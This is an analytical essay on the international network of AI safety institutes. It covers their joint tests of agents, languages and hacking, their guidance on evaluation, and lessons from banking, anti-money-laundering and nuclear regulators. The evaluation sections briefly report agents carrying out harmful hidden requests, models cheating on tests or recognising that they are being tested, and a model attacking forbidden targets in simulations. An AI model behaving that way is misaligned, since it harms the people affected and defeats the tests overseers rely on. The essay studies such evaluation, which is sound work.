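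The better model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent.

These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail by carrying out a harmful request, refusing a harmless one, or being unable to operate the tools. The Canadian team noticed that the models often resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that they were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they improved. A weak model's good safety score may therefore be little evidence that its successor will be safe.

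Two other models graded the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, respectively, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the automated graders were too lenient. One classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any other factor. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no additional successes. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

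Published accounts of the exercise disagree about which of the two models did worse when the testers made its output more random, a small example of the problem the exercise was studying. Seah and colleagues name Model E in their statistical analysis but Model F in their summary of key findings, and the UK institute's shorter account also gives Model F. Outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out which is right, because the Network did not disclose which models it tested.

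### Who ran the tests, and why the United States was missing

The list of participants in the July exercise includes every member except the United States, and the members have not published a reason. The US institute got its new name and new duties in June 2025, a few weeks before the results came out, so politics is an obvious possible explanation.

However, American involvement had already declined. The US institute co-led the first exercise, but its only recorded part in the second was to comment on the hacking results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the language tests, does not list the institute as a participant. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris meeting, and the institute, which had a small staff, may also have had other priorities.

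The United States stayed in the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists it among those who met in Vancouver that July, when the Network released the results. Although the United States did not join the exercise, the hacking tests used the US institute's version of Cybench.

The other members' roles varied too. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, checked the published records of all three exercises for who designed the tests and who ran the models. The UK and Singapore led all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in two, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in one. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model.

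Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. At first its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent tests they wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, which covered risks that the public benchmarks had missed. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, and Kenya's staff did not control the automated graders. Kiswahili was among the languages in which those graders were least reliable, and Kenya's staff were the people best placed to notice the problem.

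This could be the specialisation that analysts recommended, with each member contributing what it does best. Canada has money and technical staff, and may have chosen to work on language and analysis. The records do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Whatever the reason, a member that only translates and checks answers gets no practice in running the whole test, and will find it harder to continue testing if the leading institutes stop.

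That has become a practical concern. The Network completed three exercises in nine months, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found none that it had published in the next fifteen months, up to October 2026.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network moved from joint tests to written guidance. Its meetings show how that happened:

| Meeting | What the members produced | What later work took from it |
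|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Mission statement; results of the first exercise; research money | Common settings and software for the second exercise |
| Paris, February 2025 | Results of the language and hacking tests | Better checks on automated graders |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Results of the agent tests; research agenda on AI-generated content | Early advice on testing agents |
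| San Diego, December 2025 | Eight points of agreement; five open questions; a new name and a coordinator | Subjects for the 2026 guidance |
| Delhi, February 2026 | The San Diego list, published just before the meeting | Papers on the open questions |
| Seoul, July 2026 | First best practice document; three papers | A plan for guidance on agents |

The early exercises built on one another. In the third, for example, Singapore kept the automated grades separate from the sheets that human reviewers filled in, so that the grades would not influence the reviewers. Reviewers in the second exercise had asked for this.

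Other subjects progressed less evenly. MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety* reported that the participants in San Francisco had three priorities: AI-generated content, tests of foundation (general-purpose) models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Research on AI-generated content received more than $11 million, according to Jackson (2024) in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, and Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda for it. Testing led to the joint exercises. Risk assessment is the priority closest to frontier risk, and a year later in San Diego, the participants could not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm.

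The institutes did agree on some basic principles of good testing, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. An evaluator should state the purpose of a test in advance, give enough detail for others to repeat it, report how uncertain the result is, and check performance in different languages. Few scientists would object to these principles, but many published AI scores don't meet them.

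The list of open questions was more useful, because individual members took on some of them. By the Seoul meeting, Singapore had written about how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it. Canada had argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help an attacker or let a developer train its model on the test questions. France had advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking what decision a test could change. Nobody had yet published a Network paper on the two remaining questions, theories of harm and report templates.

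### A new name and a British coordinator

The members also decided in San Diego to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December 2025. The new name dropped "safety" and "institutes" and described a narrower programme than the mission statement had, centred on measurement and with less emphasis on agreeing what to do about the results.

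The United States was the Network's first chair. The UK later became its coordinator, with the task of turning the San Diego discussions into detailed guidance during 2026. The UK institute and its partners finished the first document by July, which is a good sign that the Network can sustain work between meetings.

The US institute describes its purpose in the Network in national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests in the group's discussions. The members, by contrast, hoped in their 2024 mission statement to help AI benefit "all of humanity".

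The American government still has a reason to stay in the network. The US institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST noted that the points agreed there reflected much of the institute's work. If other countries adopt American testing methods, American companies will face fewer unfamiliar requirements abroad. This motive may be more dependable than goodwill, but it gives the United States little reason to share access to models or findings about them.

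### What the best practice document tells evaluators to do

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not make. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft, and covers tests that software can grade without a person judging each answer. It assumes the evaluator will use an existing benchmark.

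Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could answer advanced questions about viruses. Under the guidance, it would first write down why it wants to know. A company choosing a research assistant needs to know how well the model usually performs, while a government worried about weapons needs to know the most the model can do. The evaluator would then define the ability precisely and state what the test leaves out, such as practical laboratory skill.

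Next the evaluator would look through the available benchmarks and read some of the questions. A benchmark is a poor choice if every strong model already scores near the maximum, or if the questions have been online long enough for the model to have learned the answers in training. The evaluator should also consider whether software can grade the answers fairly. The document warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score, even when they care about something else.

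The evaluator would then set the procedure. To compare two models, it must grade both by the same criteria, but it may give them different instructions if it wants the best performance from each. This rule addresses the disagreement over reading scores in the first exercise. The American team's instructions suited a test of the model's best performance, while the simpler British ones were closer to a test of its performance without special help.

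An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises may end up with instructions that work only on the questions used to test them. The document therefore recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for improving the instructions, and 20–30% that the evaluator does not look at until the final test.

This protects against inflated scores but makes them less precise. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the evaluator might keep 50 for the final test. If the model answers 30 of them correctly, it scores 60%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

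1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points either way. Two models would have to score roughly 20 points apart before the evaluator could confidently say that one was better. With all 200 questions, the margin would be about 7 points. The document acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that an evaluator with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

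Before the full run, the evaluator should try a few questions to catch faults in the code. It should keep complete records of the model's answers and the automated grader's decisions, and have people check a sample of the grades. It should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The host matters because some companies run a compressed or badly configured copy of a model, which can perform worse than the original.

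Finally, the evaluator should check whether the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested. The document recommends software that searches the records for such behaviour, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### How much of frontier risk it covers

The document excludes several kinds of test that produced most of the UK institute's important findings about frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy range in a test of an agent. Tests of propensity, or what a model tends to do, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations. Anthropic redesigned its protections because of safeguard testing. The document also excludes human uplift studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work.

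It does not cover how to interpret results either. Two institutes could follow every step, both find that a model answers 60% of the virus questions, and still disagree about whether that is dangerous. The members had promised shared approaches to interpretation, among other subjects, in 2024.

Guidance on knowledge tests still has some value. An inexpensive test can show which models need a closer look, but a careless one could wrongly clear a model that does. The advice about cheating, records and unreliable graders also applies to harder tests, and according to the paper, many of its practices suit agents. But knowledge tests are very different from the cases that most worried governments in 2026, in which agents broke into computer networks or acted against outsiders.

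There is little evidence that evaluators use the document. The AI Security Institute's July announcement named no organisation that had adopted it, but four or five months is a short time for a testing company to change its methods. When Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues assessed African evaluation projects in November, they used the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 as the closest available standard. AEF-1 covers an evaluator's access and independence more than test design, so an evaluator could follow both documents.

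European law is one way the Network's guidance could come into wider use. The document notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A company could cite the guidance when it explains to the AI Office, a member of the Network, how its tests meet that requirement. The office's staff already had practice from the 2025 exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Citations in developers' filings or evaluators' reports would be the clearest evidence that the guidance had changed anyone's practice.

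### Sustained work with important gaps

By the definition used here, the Network has done some sustained coordination as well as convening. It has met six times in under two years. Each joint exercise used lessons from the one before, and several of those lessons are in the written guidance. Members have taken on specific tasks, from grading answers in Korean to writing a paper on a limited budget, and the UK has been responsible for the guidance.

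The network's work has modestly changed what some members do. Kenya's staff wrote tests for agents, the AI Office practised running them, and Singapore corrected a result after comparing code with its partners.

The members mostly share methods and do not share early access to models. The first two exercises used open-weight models, and the models in the third were not named, nor were any described as unreleased. The September 2026 dispute over British access confirmed the warning about specialisation. If eight members had relied on the UK to test Anthropic's newest model, all eight would have had to wait.

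The members still have no common thresholds and do not recognise one another's test results. Mutual recognition would offer developers little now, because only the EU can require a test that another member's result might replace.

A coordinator also does less than the secretariat the analysts recommended. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a small permanent staff from the most developed institutes, rotating staff from other members, and joint funding so that poorer members could take part. *Safer together* compared a secretariat that moves between members with one that stays in a single country and one inside an international organisation such as the OECD. At present, one member does the organising, and its government can change that member's priorities or cut its budget.

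The most serious gap is the lack of an emergency plan. Suppose Japan's institute discovers that a model already on sale gives reliable help with a biological weapon. It would want another institute to repeat the test, someone to contact the developer, and the other members to warn their own governments without revealing the method. The Network has published no procedure for assigning these tasks or setting deadlines. The Japanese staff could telephone colleagues they had met in Vancouver or Seoul, a real benefit of those meetings, but the response would depend on who was available.

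### Does measurement have to come first?

Supporters of the Network's narrow programme can point to its first exercise, in which three capable institutes tested the same model and got reading scores of 73%, 78% and 83%. If governments had already agreed on a threshold of 80%, they would have argued about whose test was right. On this view, members need common methods before they can agree on thresholds, mutual recognition or joint warnings.

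There is also a political argument for limiting the Network to technical work. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI but has continued to help write testing guidance. If the programme had included joint decisions about dangerous models, the United States might have left, and the Network would then have lost the country where many leading developers are based. Technical work also gives new institutes something useful to do before they have access to unreleased models.

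Both arguments are reasonable, but the pace of the work weakens them. The Network jointly tested agents in July 2025, but the guidance it published a year later excluded agents and named them as a priority for the next round. In the meantime, agents had gone from failing most tasks in a public hacking benchmark to completing attacks on simulated company networks. If guidance always arrives a year or more after the abilities it covers, the members' measurements will never be good enough for them to move on.

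Members could also coordinate in ways that do not depend on better measurement. They could keep a list of people to call, agree to repeat one another's tests within a week if the results are especially alarming, and decide in advance what they would tell developers. The argument for starting with measurement explains why the Network has no common thresholds, but not why it has no emergency procedure.

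### China and India

China is not a member, although it signed the Bletchley declaration and its companies make the strongest open-weight models. In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo expected the United States and its allies to resist including the Chinese government. They suggested admitting individual scientists, university centres or technical organisations as observers or associate members, who could not vote and would see only some of the shared material. The Network has not created such a category.

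In February 2025 several Chinese universities and research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to foreign institutes. It would be a natural candidate for observer status in the Network, but an invitation is unlikely because the US institute now describes its work there partly as countering authoritarian influence. Chinese evaluators can still read and use the Network's public guidance. But they have no regular way to discuss a dangerous finding with the Network's members, and the British and American institutes have the same problem when they test a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

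India is closer to the Network but also outside it. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and a year later hosted the Delhi summit where the members met. When the Network launched, its organisers called the ten members "initial", which implied that others would follow, but the same ten were still its only members in July 2026.

India's absence affects the quality of the tests. The third exercise included Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers, and Telugu. With no Indian institute taking part, Singapore wrote the Hindi analysis. The automated graders disagreed with people most often in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili. An Indian institute could supply native speakers and local knowledge for Hindi and Telugu.

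## Designing a network that lasts: evidence from older regulators

The institutes' Network has no treaty behind it, but several older networks of regulators have lasted for decades without one. Governments tried and failed to create a global competition regime with the Havana Charter of 1947, and they never set up a world authority for banks. Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) describes how national regulators instead formed informal networks to exchange ideas, coordinate enforcement and negotiate common standards. Some of these networks changed how whole industries behaved, while others mainly changed the text of national laws.

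### Bank capital: a standard that spread

The West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed in 1974 and disrupted markets abroad. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It has met three or four times a year since 1975 and is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland.

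In the Basel Capital Accord, published in July 1988, the Committee asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is the money a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Risk-weighting means a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. A bank with £100 million of loans that counted in full needed £8 million of capital.

The Committee could not order any country to adopt this rule, but the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* records that virtually every country with active international banks introduced it. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's major international banks met the minimum. A common rule suited the supervisors because none of them wanted its own banks to hold more capital than their foreign rivals.

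The standard weakened when banks gained more control over the measurements. From the end of 1997 they could use their own models to calculate some risks, and the revised accord of 2004, Basel II, extended this freedom. If a bank's model halved the risk rating of £100 million of loans, the bank needed only £4 million of capital to report a ratio of 8%. The Basel Committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks made these calculations. An AI developer has similar freedom when it writes its own safety framework and tests its own model against it.

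After the financial crisis, the Committee began to check its members. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed every member's capital rules, and many members brought their regulations closer to the standard. Reforms in 2017 limited how far a bank's own models could lower its required capital.

### Money laundering: public lists and uneven practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has 37 member jurisdictions, but more than 200 have committed to its forty recommendations, according to Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024).

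About once a decade, a team of experts reviews a country's laws, visits the country and drafts a report. The country can dispute the draft before FATF's members discuss it and publish the final version. If the gaps are serious, FATF may put the country on a public list. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix their problems, and the "blacklist" names the worst cases. FATF relied on peer pressure for eleven years before it first tried to enforce its standards with a list, in 2000.

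In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that the lists led significantly more states to make terrorist financing a crime. Having powerful allies did not reliably keep a country off the grey list. Lawfare cites Morse's finding that at least eighteen official US allies had appeared on it.

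Other researchers dispute the financial harm. Using a fuller record of listings, they found no significant link between a country being listed and its cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks already check many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they may learn little from a warning about a whole country. But governments changed their laws because they expected the lists to hurt. A penalty that rarely occurs can therefore still have an effect, at least for as long as governments expect it.

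The laws did not always change what banks did. Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to criminalise money laundering, yet banks often fail to screen their customers as the law requires. Wealthy countries were among the worst offenders. One leak revealed that HSBC's Swiss staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Judging the institutes by how many developers have published safety frameworks could similarly overstate their influence, because developers may not follow the frameworks they publish.

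### Competition law: advice that nobody has to follow

The International Competition Network (ICN) links the authorities that police mergers and cartels. A senior American official proposed it in 2001, when other countries wanted a treaty. Slaughter (2004) explains in *A New World Order* that the United States disagreed with many of its trading partners about competition law and had much to lose in formal negotiations. By 2003 the ICN had members from more than 65 states.

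The ICN's recommendations are not binding, and they have worked best on procedure. Two merging companies operating in twenty countries may have to notify twenty authorities, each with its own forms and deadlines. The companies and the authorities all benefit if those deadlines are compatible. Verdier judged the ICN relatively successful at reducing such delays and inconsistencies, although a case study cannot show how much the authorities would have changed without it.

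Countries have not converged on one view of which mergers to allow, but Slaughter describes clusters among them. Eastern Europe followed the European Union's approach, Mexico moved towards the American one, and several South American countries combined the two.

### Nuclear power: operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a body of companies, not governments. American electricity companies created it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any plant would ruin all of them.

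The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report.

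INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. The industry's insurer also charged lower premiums for well-rated plants. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

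INPO's reputation for toughness dates from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. Their concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO supplied the evidence and professional criticism, but the NRC had the power to keep the plant closed.

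Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, compared American plants in the 1980s with those of about 2011:

| Measure for a typical plant | 1980s | About 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output produced | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure, relative to the 1980s | 1 | 1/6 |

Wallace had been a senior executive at a nuclear company, and the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from INPO's work rather than from stricter federal rules, better equipment and decades of experience. Still, the improvement was large, and INPO inspected exactly the operations that improved.

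Critics have asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects pay for it. Its board consists of those companies' chief executives. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said that they "expect us to be demanding of their performance". This claim is more believable in an industry where one company's accident can close its competitors' plants.

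### Can networks of officials govern?

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, argued that networks of officials could govern effectively without a world government. Officials in a network can only inform and persuade one another, but most have legal authority at home. A bank supervisor persuaded by colleagues in Basel can go home and order banks to hold more capital.

Slaughter also thought concern for reputation could make members behave well, because officials who meet often in a small group learn which colleagues are competent and keep their word. The Basel Committee's founders kept it small and let each member send no more than two representatives. Slaughter suggested networks could go further and admit only officials who met certain standards, because governments value membership. But Slaughter acknowledged that the evidence came from clusters of examples, and doubted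 that governments would expel a colleague for incompetence.

This argument applies only partly to the institutes, because only one of the Network's ten members, the EU's AI Office, has the kind of authority that Slaughter had in mind. A British tester, for example, may return from a Network meeting convinced that a developer's practice is dangerous, but can only ask the developer to stop.

Verdier summarised the case against Slaughter in a 2009 Opinio Juris blog post, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, which has the same title as the article. He argued that regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, so they fight over any standard that would burden one country more than another. A bank supervisor cannot settle such a fight by offering a concession on farm trade. The network therefore tends to weaken the standard or accept what the most powerful state wants.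 Later, members come under pressure to break the rule, and the network cannot stop them. In Verdier's account, for example, the 1988 accord raised bank capital worldwide in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually persuaded their national supervisors to apply it more loosely.

Enforcement matters for some agreements and not for others, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two countries promise to hold their AI developers to a costly testing standard. Each gains 4 if both keep the promise and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gains 5 because its developers move faster, and the other gains 1. Each country does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both kept it.

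Now add a review that catches a broken promise with probability *p* and imposes a cost *c*. Breaking the promise is worth 5 − *pc* if the other country complies and 2 − *pc* if it does not. Keeping it is worth 4 and 1. In both cases, a country does better to keep its promise when

*pc* > 1.

If reviewers catch half of all violations, a violator must lose more than twice what it gains for the rule to deter it. If it loses nothing when caught, even perfect inspection won't deter it. An agreement on how to report test scores is easier to maintain, because an institute gains little by using a format its partners can't read. The International Competition Network's (ICN) work on merger deadlines was of this easier kind.

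Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) argues that Verdier asked too much of networks, since countries break treaties too and solving coordination problems is a real achievement. But it says networks perhaps deserve "two cheers, rather than three", and concedes that the Basel Committee had made almost no response to the financial crisis then under way.

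Later events support parts of both positions. The Basel Committee started reviewing its members three years after this exchange, so an informal network can develop some of the monitoring that Verdier found missing. FATF's lists also changed national laws, but mostly in countries with less financial power than FATF's leading members, which fits Verdier's view that strong states impose their standards. Progress was also uneven within finance, where detailed rules on bank capital had long existed alongside negligible progress on hedge funds and credit rating agencies (Verdier 2013).

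### Five conditions for a lasting network

Five features recur in these cases, although no network needed all of them for every task.

| Condition | Clearest example | Does the institutes' Network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretariat | INPO, with about 400 employees | No. The UK institute coordinates |
| Peer review with consequences | INPO's grades | No. Members run joint tests but do not review one another |
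| A market or regulator that rewards compliance | The nuclear industry's insurer | Not yet. European law could provide one |
| Members who control access to something valuable | FATF's richest members, with their banks and investors | Only some members, acting alone |
| Shared interest in the outcome | Nuclear companies after Three Mile Island | For measurement, yes. For restraining developers, only in part |

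The ICN achieved its procedural successes without a large central staff, so the Network can probably keep publishing guidance under a British coordinator. Reviewing members is harder, because someone has to choose the reviewers, keep the records and check later that faults have been fixed. Before the Network's 2024 launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that it was more a gathering of entities than an entity itself.

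Every option that *Safer together* considered for hosting a secretariat has drawbacks. A secretariat that rotates between countries may lose institutional knowledge at each move, and one that stays in a single country may look biased. An international organisation could offer legal immunity and divide the costs according to national income, but it could be slow, and developers might find it harder to share models with it. The dispute over British access in September 2026 is another reason not to place the secretariat under one government. A small staff inside an international organisation could manage reviews and guidance without handling unreleased models, which would avoid much of the difficulty over model sharing.

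The Network also lacks an outside body that rewards good work. The nuclear insurer used INPO's ratings to set its prices, without inspecting plants to INPO's standard itself, and this gave companies a financial reason to care about the ratings. The AI Office could create a similar incentive by giving more weight to evaluations whose methods the Network had reviewed. Government purchasers and insurers could also ask for such evaluations.

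The hardest condition for the Network to meet is controlling access to something valuable. The American government can restrict who receives American models, and the EU can restrict what reaches its market, but the Network itself can do neither. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole membership because of the risk of leaks. They also suspected that companies cooperated with the British and American institutes partly because the companies had operations in those countries and felt pressure from their governments. Developers have little comparable reason to worry about displeasing the Network.

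Because all four bodies survived, it is difficult to tell which features helped them last. The oil spill commission describes two failures that offer a comparison. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of falling house prices. American electricity companies also wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the environmental regulator deferred to it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash slurry. In both cases the companies' own efforts replaced a regulator, whereas INPO's inspectors worked alongside one.

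### Where the comparison breaks down

A large bank needs permission to operate in many countries, so foreign supervisors have some power over it. Most frontier developers answer mainly to the United States or China, and the events of September 2026 showed that one host state could interrupt another country's testing with a request. If both governments reject a standard, the Network's nine other members cannot impose it by agreeing among themselves. But this concentration would make an agreement easier to reach, because few governments and companies would have to accept it.

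Among the AI safety institutes, power and expertise are also in different countries. The American securities regulator had both the largest market and the most experience, and Slaughter describes how it trained hundreds of foreign officials in its methods, partly to extend its own reach. Britain's institute has a larger technical staff than the American one and the most widely used testing software, but most of the developers are in the United States. Other institutes can copy British methods without gaining any influence over the release of an American model.

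The older networks had far more time than AI safety institutes have. Thirteen years passed between the Basel Committee's first meeting and its capital accord, and banks then had more than four years to comply. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in the two years between INPO inspections and double twenty times in the decade between FATF reviews. At that rate, a standard that names particular tests would be out of date before most members had adopted it.

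AI developers also differ from nuclear companies in ways that make an INPO for AI difficult. James Ellis, a retired admiral who had led INPO, listed the nuclear industry's advantages in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015): a single crisis that had frightened every company, regional markets with little competition, nearly identical technology, and few secrets to protect.

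Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The accidents of 2026 embarrassed several of them, but no accident has changed the AI industry the way Three Mile Island changed nuclear power.

INPO is now finding out how well its model works with newcomers. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others had not ruled out joining, but an adviser to one said it was "too early" to commit. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and they have less reason to feel responsible for the industry's reputation. A club of the leading AI developers could have the same trouble with a new competitor.

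Institutes are better placed than developers to inspect one another. They do not compete for customers, they already share software, and the first joint exercise showed that they can find mistakes in one another's results. The older regulators' practice of peer review would therefore suit the Network, provided it is quick and examines how an institute tests instead of fixing a list of tests. An independent secretariat and an outside user for the results would suit it too. Public blacklists of countries would not, because the Network has no equivalent of the banks and investors whose reactions governments feared.

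### A peer review of one evaluation

Suppose France's institute tests an open-weight model on a simulated company network. The model takes over the network in 6 of 20 attempts, and the institute concludes that the model is not yet a reliable attacker. The Network decides to review the evaluation.

The members first have to agree on terms. Reviewers need the code, the settings, the full record of every attempt and the private test, which they must promise not to copy or reuse. They can obtain the model without permission because its weights are public. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to consent, and the reviewers might have to work on the French institute's computers.

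In a chapter for a 2019 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, INPO said it had cut its teams to as few as six people for the best plants, including one from the plant under review. The Network's team could also have six people: two from a secretariat, three testers on loan from other institutes, and one French tester to explain what the institute did.

The obvious check is to run the test again. The reviewers do so with the same settings, and the model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, or 45%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

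1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.30,

or 30 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, each team would need about 160 attempts. At $168 an attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest range, that comes to about $27,000 for each team.

Reading the records of the original attempts takes fewer resources and may reveal more. The reviewers find that the simulated network had crashed in 4 of the 14 failures. Excluding those attempts raises the success rate from 6 of 20 to 6 of 16, or 37.5%. They also find that the model often ran out of its computing allowance while still making progress. When they double the allowance, the model succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The French institute had recorded its results honestly but drawn the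 wrong conclusion from them.

The reviewers would report separately on the method and the conclusion. The French institute would answer each point in writing, correct its published result and say when it would repair the test. Someone from the secretariat would check the repair, as INPO does at its next inspection. The public version could leave out details that would help an attacker.

The review also needs a consequence. The AI Office could decline to rely on an evaluation until a serious fault was fixed, or other members could stop citing the evaluation. INPO can suspend a company that refuses to improve, but by 2019 it had never needed to do so, because it could first take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. The Network could likewise write to the minister responsible for an institute that ignored a serious finding.

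If the Network reviewed each of its ten members once a year, and each review took six people three weeks, the work would take 180 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time staff. Ten governments could afford that. Political consent may be harder to get, particularly from the United States, where officials told the institute in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on models. Members could begin with Kimi K3, because its weights are public and a third institute could check a result that the British and American institutes have already published.
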